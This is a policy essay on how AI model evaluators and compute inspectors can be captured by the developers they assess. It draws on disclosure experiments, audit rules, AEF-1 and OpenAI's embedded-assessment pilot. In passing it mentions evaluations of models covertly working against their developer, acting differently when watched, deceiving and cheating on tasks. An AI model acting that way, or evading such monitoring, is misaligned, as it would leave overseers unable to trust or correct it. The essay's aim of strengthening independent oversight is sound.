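| What the auditor discloses | How it might change behaviour | Who has to read it and act |
|---|---|---|
| Interests, such as fees, shares and job offers | Readers trust the report less, and auditors may avoid ties they would be embarrassed to disclose | Readers, who must decide how far to discount the report, and a supervisor that can replace the auditor or order a back-check |
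| The person responsible | That person's own reputation depends on the report | Supervisors and employers who keep a record of each person's past work |
| Results and limits | The client may fix problems before publication, and outsiders can compare the report with later events | Customers, investors, journalists and the supervisor |

Disclosing an interest shows that an auditor has a reason to be biased, but not how biased its report is. Suppose 30% of AI models have a serious problem and every sound model passes its audit. If an auditor wrongly passes 20% of the models with a problem, about 8% of its passes are false, and if it wrongly passes 80% of them, about 26% are false. A supervisor who knows only that the auditor had a job offer from the developer would need back-checks to tell which figure is closer to the true rate.

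### Advisers who admitted a conflict

Disclosure can even make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), volunteers guessed how much money was in jars of coins. They saw each jar for a few seconds from about a metre away and earned more for guessing accurately. Each guesser had an adviser who could examine the jar up close, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and suggested a value.

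The experimenters paid some advisers according to how accurate the guesser was, so these advisers had no reason to mislead anyone. They paid the other advisers more for a high guess, and told some of the guessers about this incentive.

Advisers with no conflict suggested about $16.50 on average. Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested about $20 when the guesser didn't know about their incentive, and about $24 when the guesser knew. Guessers who knew discounted the advice more, but not enough to cancel the extra exaggeration. Their guesses averaged about $18, compared with $17 among those who did not know and $14 among those whose adviser had no conflict. They also made larger errors and earned less money, while their advisers earned more.

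Cain and his co-authors suggest two reasons why the advisers exaggerated more. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice may inflate it to compensate. Disclosure can also make advisers feel free to mislead, because they have given the listener fair warning. Their 2011 paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, reports support for both explanations. It also reports a partial remedy, since people discounted biased advice better when they could compare it directly with unbiased advice. For audits, this is an argument for publishing a second evaluation beside the first.

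Later experiments gave mixed results on how general the problem is. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang reported in 2009 that disclosure reduced bias when listeners could pay to punish their advisers. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy repeated the coin-jar task with advisers who had reputations to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can worsen bias, but may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. However, the clients in their experiment needed the truth, whereas a client choosing an auditor usually wants to pass the audit.

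Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt many of the results that favour disclosure. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. A doctor with a conflict of interest may sincerely believe their own advice, and patients may find it harder to discount as a result. The same would be true of an evaluator who had come to share a developer's view of its safeguards.

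Disclosure has a better record when the adviser can still avoid the conflict. In experiments that Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein published in 2014, advisers could choose whether to take on a conflict of interest, and more of them declined when they would have to disclose it. An AI evaluator can similarly refuse a grant or sell shares to have nothing to declare. Disclosure can't have this effect on ties that already exist, such as a marriage or a previous job.

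None of these experiments studied audits, and a regulator should be a more careful reader than a volunteer guessing at coins. The regulator could set the consequence of each kind of disclosure in advance. For instance, a recent job at the developer could bar someone from leading the evaluation, and a large donation from the developer's employees could trigger an automatic back-check. Readers would then not have to work out for themselves how much less to trust the report.

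### Naming the audit partner

Accounting regulators have tried to make individual auditors more careful by publishing their names. Since 2009 the partner in charge of a British company's audit has had to sign the report in their own name. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Audit Partner Signature*, a 2013 paper by Joseph Carcello and Chan Li, found that after the change companies showed fewer signs of managing their profits, and auditors issued more qualified reports, which state reservations about the accounts. Investors also seemed to find reported profits more informative. Audit fees rose too, which suggests auditors did more work or charged for the extra personal risk.

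American regulators began publishing audit partners' names in 2017. In a 2019 paper, *What's in a Name?*, Lauren Cunningham and three co-authors compared audits before and after the change, using as controls several groups of companies that the rule should not have affected. They found no consistent improvement in audit quality or rise in fees.

The British rule requires the partner to sign the report, whereas the American rule requires the firm to name the partner on a separate form filed with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. This difference might explain the results, because signing a report may make a partner feel more responsible for it. American partners may also have had less to fear from publicity, because the board's inspectors could already identify who had led each audit.

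The timing of the British change is another possible explanation. It took effect during the financial crisis, when auditors had many other reasons to be cautious. Carcello and Li also compared British companies with companies abroad, but the crisis affected countries differently. The American study covered a calmer period but measured only the first effects of the rule, so it could have missed a benefit that grows as each partner builds up a public record.

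Such records can be informative. In a 2015 study of Swedish companies, Robert Knechel, Ann Vanstraelen and Mikko Zerni found that audit partners who had been too lenient or too strict with some clients tended to err the same way with others. A supervisor who knew the partners' names could direct extra checks to the lenient ones. AI evaluators write too few reports for this to work quickly. If someone leads two evaluations a year and a back-checker repeats half of them, the supervisor will have only five comparisons after five years.

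A long list of authors on an evaluation report credits everyone who helped but may leave nobody clearly answerable for the conclusion. The report could instead name the person who decided that the evidence was good enough and the person at the developer who confirmed that the evaluators had received what they asked for. Both would then have their reputations at stake.

### New York's audits of hiring software

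New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, relies on publishing audit results. An employer that uses certain software to screen job applicants must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also post a summary online and notify applicants. The auditor calculates how often the software favours people of each sex and ethnic group. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, for example, the women's rate is 0.7 times the men's.

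But the law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, software does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters also read applications can decide that the law does not cover its software, and it need not explain or disclose that decision.

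For their 2024 paper *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to applicants from 13.

The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may have used no such software, and others may have decided theirs was exempt. Outsiders could not tell from the absence of an audit which employers were ignoring the law.

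Publishing could also cost an employer more than staying silent. The fine is $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, although each day can count as a separate violation. A published audit that shows a large gap between groups could help rejected applicants sue for discrimination. American regulators have long treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a warning sign, and the example above falls below that threshold. Employers with good results have less to fear from publishing, so published audits may make hiring software look fairer than it is.

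Enforcement has been weak. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and received only two between July 2023 and June 2025, according to a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The city's helpline sent three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the wrong place. Applicants were unlikely to complain in any case, because they may not know that software screened them unless the employer posts the notice.

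A law on AI audits could define its scope by something the developer can't easily reinterpret, such as the computing power used to train a model. Any such threshold will miss some dangerous models and catch some harmless ones. A developer that thinks its model is exempt could file its reasons with the supervisor, who would publish the decision. The public could then tell an exempt model from one that is missing a required audit.

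### Reporting what the client removed

Even a published result can mislead if the client has removed the evidence against it. METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic shows how an evaluator can disclose such redactions. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended significantly on the redacted material. The report includes a table of important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers speed up their work.

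This was more informative than the arrangement METR had used earlier in the year. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared internal models and information about how they used and monitored them. The companies could redact information about themselves, and METR explicitly mentioned a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledges that this was a subjective judgement and that it removed some interesting supporting details without telling readers.

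A list of redactions helps readers judge how cautious to be, but it doesn't let them check the conclusion. Checking it would require a second evaluator, or a supervisor with security clearance, to read the redacted evidence and publish only whether it supports the report. The companies in the pilot could also have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of their information. If one had left after seeing an unwelcome private report, readers might never have known it had taken part.

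### The AI Evaluator Forum's standard

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, in December 2025 to standardise such disclosures. It covers evaluators' independence, access and transparency. Evaluators largely wrote the standard themselves. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page, and METR's staff contributed to the standard, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

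AEF-1 has few outright prohibitions on conflicts of interest. Section 2.2 requires that the developer of the system under evaluation exercised no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Section 2.3 requires the evaluator to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy, but the evaluator writes that policy. Transluce's policy bars people from evaluating a developer they work for or have a significant financial interest in.

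Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to clearly disclose any other potential conflict relevant to the evaluation, including shares in the evaluator held by the developer or a competitor, and staff who also work for either of them. An evaluator could have a team member who also works for the developer and still comply with this section by disclosing it, though the evaluator's own policy might forbid this, as Transluce's does.

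The standard ends with a checklist that turns these conditions into questions about a particular evaluation. One question is whether any staff working on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". The evaluator publishes the completed checklist with its report. Publishing it makes evaluations easier to compare, and a false answer would embarrass the evaluator if discovered. But evaluators complete the checklist themselves, so its value depends on their honesty and on which questions it includes.

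In September 2026, over 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks evaluators to reduce their conflicts of interest as well as disclose them. The letter says that frontier AI companies should not own or govern embedded evaluators or do other significant business with them, and that these evaluators should accept no reward that depends on their findings.

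### Bak-Coleman's objections

On 3 December 2026 Bak-Coleman published a detailed criticism of AEF-1. People involved with the standard had recommended AEF-1 in response to Bak-Coleman's first essay on evaluators' independence. Bak-Coleman complains that the document is about 19 pages long but ignores the large body of research on conflicts of interest. By comparison, the policy that many medical journals use is about a page long.

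The objection about jobs is largely right. The checklist question covers only simultaneous work, so someone who left the developer last month or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. The general duty in section 2.4 is broad enough to include both cases, and METR disclosed its team member's job talks with Anthropic even though it answered no to the narrower question. But another METR report did not list a contributor's recent employment at OpenAI in its checklist. A question about the previous four years and any current job talks would cover most of these cases.

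The rules on family are also narrow. AEF-1 addresses shares held directly by a spouse, a partner in a similar relationship or a dependant. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who gives his shares in a developer to his sister before assessing it, and whose father has invested in the same company. No specific question on the checklist would reveal either interest, though the general duty might if the evaluator considered the relatives' shares a potential conflict. METR's reasonable-outsider test is a useful addition for friendships.

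Bak-Coleman's point about competitors is also correct, though its practical importance is less clear. Section 2.2 forbids control by the developer under evaluation but not by its rivals. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire, which studies how AI models work internally, would be one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still owns the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but not prohibit the assessment. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

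A rival's influence would be more likely to produce an unfairly harsh report than a false pass. But two developers that each controlled the other's evaluator could agree to be lenient. The September letter would rule this out because it opposes ownership or governance of an evaluator by any frontier AI company. Two American heart associations have a milder rule for the experts who write their medical guidelines. Someone with ties to the maker of a competing drug may discuss the affected recommendations but not vote on them. An evaluator with a similar tie could help run the tests and leave the conclusions to colleagues.

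Disclosure rules cannot remove an evaluator's wish to be invited back. METR was unusually frank about this in its report on the four companies, writing that its need for good working relationships had influenced the exercise's design, including the option to leave silently, and had made it less ready to challenge redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

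METR stands by its conclusions, and it had no obvious reason to admit these pressures except honesty. But a reader who knows about the pressures still cannot tell which claims METR would have made if its access had been secure. A law that guaranteed access would remove much of the pressure, as would a multi-assessment contract that the developer could not cancel after a bad report.

Bak-Coleman's last objection is that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Members' own policies only partly fill this gap. Transluce reports how much of its money comes from developers' employees, but counts only people who worked for a developer when they gave. The total would therefore exclude donations from a former employee with valuable shares or from an outside investor.

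Researchers who trace funding face the same limits. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* matched 519 evaluations in 75 system cards (the reports developers publish about their models) to the organisations behind them. Developers did 68% of the evaluations themselves. A small group of charities, companies and governments supplied much of the funding, and some outside evaluators received money from developers they helped to evaluate. The paper could cover only funding that somebody had disclosed.

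In the first essay, Bak-Coleman anticipates the reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable funds and that former employees have sold theirs. Bak-Coleman answers that structure matters more than any one person's intentions, because the public has to believe that evaluators are independent. This is a fair point about trust, but such details still affect how much temptation a person faces, since someone who has sold their shares no longer gains when the developer's value rises. AEF-1 could require evaluators to name every large donor and state whether the donor has a substantial stake in a frontier developer.

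The Forum could fairly answer that AEF-1 sets only minimum conditions and that METR and Transluce have stricter rules of their own. But a developer could choose an evaluator that meets only the minimum, and that evaluator could describe itself as compliant with AEF-1, just as a stricter one could.

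## How model evaluators could be captured

An AI developer can influence an evaluation without bribing the evaluator. It usually decides which evaluators to invite, what they may examine and for how long, and it often reviews the report before publication. Each decision may have a good reason, such as security, so outsiders have trouble telling ordinary caution from pressure. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let staff from four outside organisations work inside the company, and some of those organisations published their terms.

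### From contract to publication

The developer chooses its evaluator and can favour one that has been easy to work with, which gives evaluators a reason to be accommodating. Some contracts also let the developer approve each member of the evaluation team. The developer needs this power for security, but could use it to keep out a known critic.

OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offered to pay all its outside assessors, in money, free use of its models or both, and that some declined. It never made payment depend on the results. That removes the most direct incentive to write a favorable report, but an evaluator still can't be sure of getting another contract after a harsh one.

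The amount of free model use a developer provides also limits what an evaluator can find. Suppose a model misbehaves once in every 10,000 attempts on average. An evaluator with enough credit for 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of seeing the behaviour, while one with enough for 1,000 has only a 10% chance. The developer can therefore weaken a test just by limiting free credit to save money.

A funder can also ask an evaluator to keep the funding secret. In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI had paid for it, but Epoch had agreed not to disclose this until around the launch of OpenAI's o3 model that December, when OpenAI announced a record score of about 25%. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was funding the project. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems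 and solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train on them. Epoch kept some problems back for its own checks.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement. Epoch later measured the public version of o3 at about 10%, but that was a different version of the model, tested with less computing power. One of Epoch's leaders conceded that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. The harm to Epoch's reputation came from a contract term rather than the quality of its work, since it could have told contributors without changing any of the problems.

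The contract also sets the scope. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI had published four priority areas and seven principles for outside assessors. A developer knows its systems and may well pick the right areas, but it can also leave out an awkward one. Apollo Research, a British evaluator that studies whether models scheme against their developers, proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluators start from the developer's own safety claims and try to verify or disprove them. This would tie the scope to what the developer wants others to believe, though the developer could still avoid a test by not making the claim.

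Evaluators can't test a model thoroughly on a short deadline. METR had less time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini than an earlier OpenAI model, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, and METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. Deadlines are tightest just before a release, when a delay would hurt the developer most. METR avoided this problem in its risk report on four companies in early 2026 by designing the report to be repeated at intervals, independent of any product launch.

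An evaluator's depth of access determines which problems it could find. Until recently, many outside teams tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a dangerous model internally for months before selling it. The risk also depends on how closely the company watches the model, and an evaluator can't learn that by testing only the model.

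The developer may review an evaluator's draft before publication. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 required assessors to get written approval before publishing, and OpenAI said it checked drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. One excerpt treated the assessor's own work and the terms of the contract as confidential, so an assessor bound by it could not freely tell readers how the contract had limited the work. For some information, confidentiality ended after two years, which is a long time given the pace of AI development.

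Finally, the evaluator may hope to work with the developer again. METR has admitted that its need for good relations with developers affected the design of its four-company report.

Even if nobody lies, small chances of losing a finding at each stage of an evaluation add up. In a hypothetical example, a model has one serious fault. There is an 80% chance that the agreed scope covers it, an 80% chance that the evaluator has enough access to see it, and an 80% chance that there is enough time to find it. The evaluator then has a 90% chance of including it in the draft, and the finding has a 90% chance of surviving review. The public would learn of the fault only 41% of the time. If the chance at every stage were 95%, the public would learn of it 77% of the time.

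### OpenAI's four assessors

The Hugging Face attack greatly strengthened the case for giving evaluators deeper access. Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators with an employee's access. On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

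On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table draws on their announcements and the terms Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Task | People and time | Money | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months | Usually charges a market-rate fee | Selected models, including unreleased and half-trained ones, with training records, monitoring systems and some researchers |
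| Goodfire | Examining models' inner workings to monitor and debug training | Specialists working with OpenAI's researchers | A company that OpenAI reportedly considered buying for over $5 billion | The internals of models |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it | Two assessments planned, the second on monitoring | Refuses funding from AI companies | Versions of the model saved during that run, transcripts and monitoring records |
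| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks from early December | No fee, but OpenAI pays for computing and equipment | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, with their written reasoning, past transcripts and safety documents |

METR has the most freedom over its method. Within the chosen training run, it sets its own priorities and decides which experiments to try next. But the run is fixed, so readers can't learn much about OpenAI's other training from METR's first report.

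Apollo Research and OpenAI have previously worked together to test OpenAI's methods for training models not to scheme and to study how models behave when they know someone is watching, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo therefore knows where to look for problems, but it may also have to judge methods it helped improve. Accountants would treat that as a reason for someone else to judge those methods.

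Goodfire's task is hardly an audit. OpenAI's researchers will be the main readers of its findings and will use them to improve their models, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement closely resembles contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that Goodfire turned down OpenAI's interest in buying it because it thought it could be more valuable without a sale. If the report is right, the refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but OpenAI could return and offer more. When a possible buyer might pay billions for a company, the owners have far more to lose from a quarrel with that buyer than any evaluation fee.

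Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of an agreement. OpenAI must approve each team member and may screen for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. Transluce can ask for more access during the assessment, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If the two sides disagree, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company.

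OpenAI's protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Transluce's announcement gives neither the length of a cooling-off period nor the jobs it would cover.

### What the assessors may publish

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affected its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Transluce has similar rights and keeps editorial control of its report. Both can describe the conditions they worked under, and Transluce will do so using the AEF-1 checklist. This improves on the 2025 contract that made its own terms confidential.

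Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found a serious fault in such a model, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the full findings, but it could not tell the public. OpenAI has a commercial reason for the rule, since published results could give competitors an early view of unreleased models. But Apollo thinks some of the worst dangers may arise during internal use. Delaying publication for a fixed number of months would protect most of the commercial secrets and still let the public see the findings.

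Under a separate rule, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and from junior staff who misunderstand a project. It also gives the company control over testimony against it, since the accounts of several witnesses may be the only evidence of some failures.

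Asking OpenAI to confirm what an interviewee said could also expose the interviewee. If only three people attended a meeting, OpenAI could probably guess who had described it. An assessor could protect people better by collecting similar points from many interviews and asking about them together, or by taking the most sensitive points to the committee without names.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

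Critics say these terms fall well short of an employee's access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches its team, Apollo has to involve the company before discussing anything substantive.

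Von Arx thinks employees matter because they can point out problems that assessors wouldn't know to ask about. An outsider who asks for one monitoring system's records may never learn that another system failed. Access to the company's Slack would help for the same reason. But it would also expose staff's private complaints, personal information and much else unrelated to safety, so a company could reasonably hesitate to open all of it. It might let assessors search particular channels instead.

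Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had treated Apollo's job as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite conclusion. Apollo complained in public with months of work still ahead of it, which is some evidence that it has not been captured, since a captured assessor would probably have kept quiet.

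OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who runs this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. These are fair reasons for starting small, but they don't explain why Altman promised more in September. Mowshowitz notes that the November announcement refers to OpenAI's commitments to the White House and not to that promise. He is still glad about the pilot, because OpenAI is doing it voluntarily and the partners are credible.

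Anthropic's arrangements look partly similar. It also chooses its own evaluators, and METR could describe but not prevent the redactions to its autumn 2026 assessment of the company. But METR was assessing how much AI was speeding up research across the whole company, which is a broader subject than one training run or one set of tests.

METR's report on Anthropic worried many people in the field and led to calls for new regulation, according to NPR, so redactions did not stop an important finding from getting out. But the news that Anthropic's AI greatly speeds up research could impress investors, even if it may also alarm regulators. A report that Anthropic's safeguards had failed would be a harder test of the arrangement.

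### The three dismissed researchers

An evaluator inside a company depends on employees to explain the company's systems. On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety team members, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and that Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's side of that investigation.

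OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken clear policies. It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company denied the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said its work required a high degree of trust. OpenAI has not published the evidence.

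The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access to it for recruiting, and that she had asked the company to remove the access once she no longer needed it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. According to their joint letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. The three also deny leaking to The Information concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model.

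An outsider can't tell who is right. A company that gives evaluators access needs rules on what staff may send them, and OpenAI could have found a serious breach that it can't describe in public. But the three accounts give details that OpenAI's lacks. A neutral investigator could read the messages and publish a short finding on whether the material sent to METR went beyond what OpenAI had authorised.

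The letter warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access. OpenAI did not end that work, and by November it had planned two further assessments with METR. The terms were narrower than Altman had promised, but no public evidence links that to the dismissals.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell assessors. In the earlier example, 12 people know about a false pass and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. If the dismissals reduced that to 1%, the chance that at least one would report it would fall from 46% to 11%. The approved list makes this worse, because employees who are not on it can't have a serious conversation with Apollo without OpenAI knowing. Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers speak out, takes the dismissals as evidence that AI companies can't safely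 police themselves (*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, 2026).

### Auditors by 31 December

In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an AI accord with the White House. It contained four commitments and no dates. On 3 December, after a meeting with the government's AI task force, the White House published deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

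- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. The listed commitment on auditing is only to hire an external auditor. It doesn't define "external", so a company could apparently hire a firm that already sells it consulting, or an evaluator that a business partner has invested in. It also doesn't specify whether the auditor may publish, whether the government will see the report, or whether the company can dismiss an auditor it dislikes.

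The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because companies will hire their auditors a month before the internal standards are due. An auditor could take the job without knowing what it will have to check. Each company will write its own standards, and if they turn out to be weak, the auditor can truthfully report that the company meets them.

A rush to hire could also help evaluators. Six rich companies need auditors by the same date and few organisations are qualified, so a good evaluator could insist on the right to publish and on payment in advance. This would work only if companies cared about the auditor's quality. A company that only wanted to meet the deadline could hire a large consulting firm with little experience of testing AI models, and under the accord it would still have met the deadline.

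OpenAI presents its pilot as meeting its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds that claim plausible. If the White House agrees, the terms OpenAI negotiated with Apollo and Transluce may become the template for the other five companies.

### European rules for outside evaluators

The European Union has written more detailed rules. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

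Under the code's safety chapter, developers of the most capable models commit to having independent evaluators test for each large-scale danger, such as help with biological weapons. The evaluators need relevant expertise, good security and a willingness to protect trade secrets. The developer must give them adequate access, information and time. It must not store or analyse their test runs without permission, a rule that makes it harder to train a model on the evaluators' questions.

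A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days. A developer that wanted to avoid strict evaluators could set requirements so high that nobody met them, but it would have to justify itself to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models. It must also explain its choice when it appoints an evaluator.

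The code therefore improves access and time, and calls for reasons, but the developer still appoints the evaluator. The AI Act goes further by letting the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model if the AI Office lacks the information it needs or suspects a serious risk. The Commission can also demand access to the model, including its source code, and a company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These experts would owe their appointment to the Commission rather than the developer. But the power is for particular cases, and developers will know their usual evaluators much better than they know an expert who might come once.

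### Government evaluators inside companies

The SAFE AI Act, a US discussion draft described in Transformer's survey of AI bills, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, in roles that OpenAI has given to contractors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly stations its own inspectors at nuclear power plants, and it limits how long they stay at the same plant so that they don't grow too close to the operators.

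A government official doesn't depend on the developer for future contracts, and a law could guarantee access to the developer's staff, records and messages. The future business at stake for the official's employer (R in the earlier inequality) would then be almost zero. But the official might still hope for a much better paid job at the developer, and might still come to share the developer's view of its problems.

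Inspectors who work for the government can still differ in strictness, as American bank supervisors do. The law makes federal and state supervisors take turns examining certain state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, so researchers can compare how the two treat the same bank. *Inconsistent Regulators*, a 2014 paper by Sumit Agarwal and three co-authors, found that federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Banks also reported worse assets under federal supervisors. More lenient supervision was associated with more bank failures.

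The researchers found no sign that the hope of jobs in banking explained the gap. State supervisors seemed to give more weight to the local economy and, to some extent, had fewer resources. A national government might similarly be captured without any friendships or job offers, going easy on a developer that it saw as essential to competing with China or whose models its armed forces used.

The banking arrangement suggests limiting the problem by having two bodies with different loyalties take turns examining the same developer. A government evaluator and an independent non-profit could alternate years, and a persistent gap between their findings would show that one was more lenient. With so few developers, though, the gap could take years to become clear.

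### The pilot against the field evidence

Researchers have measured the effects of several safeguards in other fields. OpenAI's pilot includes parts of some of them.

| Safeguard | Where researchers found an effect | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the client appoints and pays the auditor | Gujarat, as part of a package that cut false passes by about 80% | OpenAI chose all four assessors, though METR and Transluce take no fee |
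| A second team checks the auditor's work | The same package in Gujarat, and inspections of accounting firms | The assessors have mostly different tasks |
| The person in charge changes | Chinese company audits, around the handover | Transluce and OpenAI already intend a follow-up in early 2027 |
| A bad result has consequences for the client | Brazilian audits that led to prosecutions | The pilot is voluntary, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings |

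Refusing a fee helps less than the Gujarat results might suggest. Pollution auditors could use the same equipment at any factory, and mainly stood to lose money. An embedded assessor also stands to lose access, which determines what research it can do and how much attention its reports receive. Transluce is particularly exposed because it may be negotiating its next, larger assignment while OpenAI reviews its draft. Its six weeks end in mid-January, and the details of the follow-up are not final. Covering both assessments with a single contract that OpenAI could not cancel would remove most of this pressure.

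The committee could be the strongest part of the arrangement, because OpenAI's 2025 commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware allow the committee to stop the release of a model. However, it belongs to the organisation that controls the client. It would be a more convincing supervisor if it published its response to each report, including any advice it decided not to follow.

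The pilot's biggest gap is the lack of a second measurement. OpenAI could add a small back-check with little extra effort, because Apollo and METR will both be looking for misbehaviour during training and already have permission to work inside the company. OpenAI could give them the same random sample of transcripts and have each record its judgements before seeing the other's. Transluce or the committee could then publish how often Apollo and METR disagreed.

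## How compute inspectors could be captured

Counting chips leaves less room for honest disagreement than judging a model, but the count is unreliable if the servers are fake or if someone else chooses which ones the inspector sees. American prosecutors allege that in 2025 smugglers filled a warehouse with replica servers and showed them to auditors after sending the real ones to China.

### What an inspector would check

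Training a forbidden model takes the same hardware as training a permitted one, so an inspector can't learn what a company uses its chips for just by counting or locating them. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a method with three parts:

1. Each chip's built-in software, or firmware, occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns during training.
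2. The developer keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector takes snapshots from a random sample of chips and asks for the record that matches each one. The two sides then check that retraining from this record would produce the same weights. A snapshot without a matching record suggests an undeclared run.
3. Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can train a model on chips the inspector doesn't know about.

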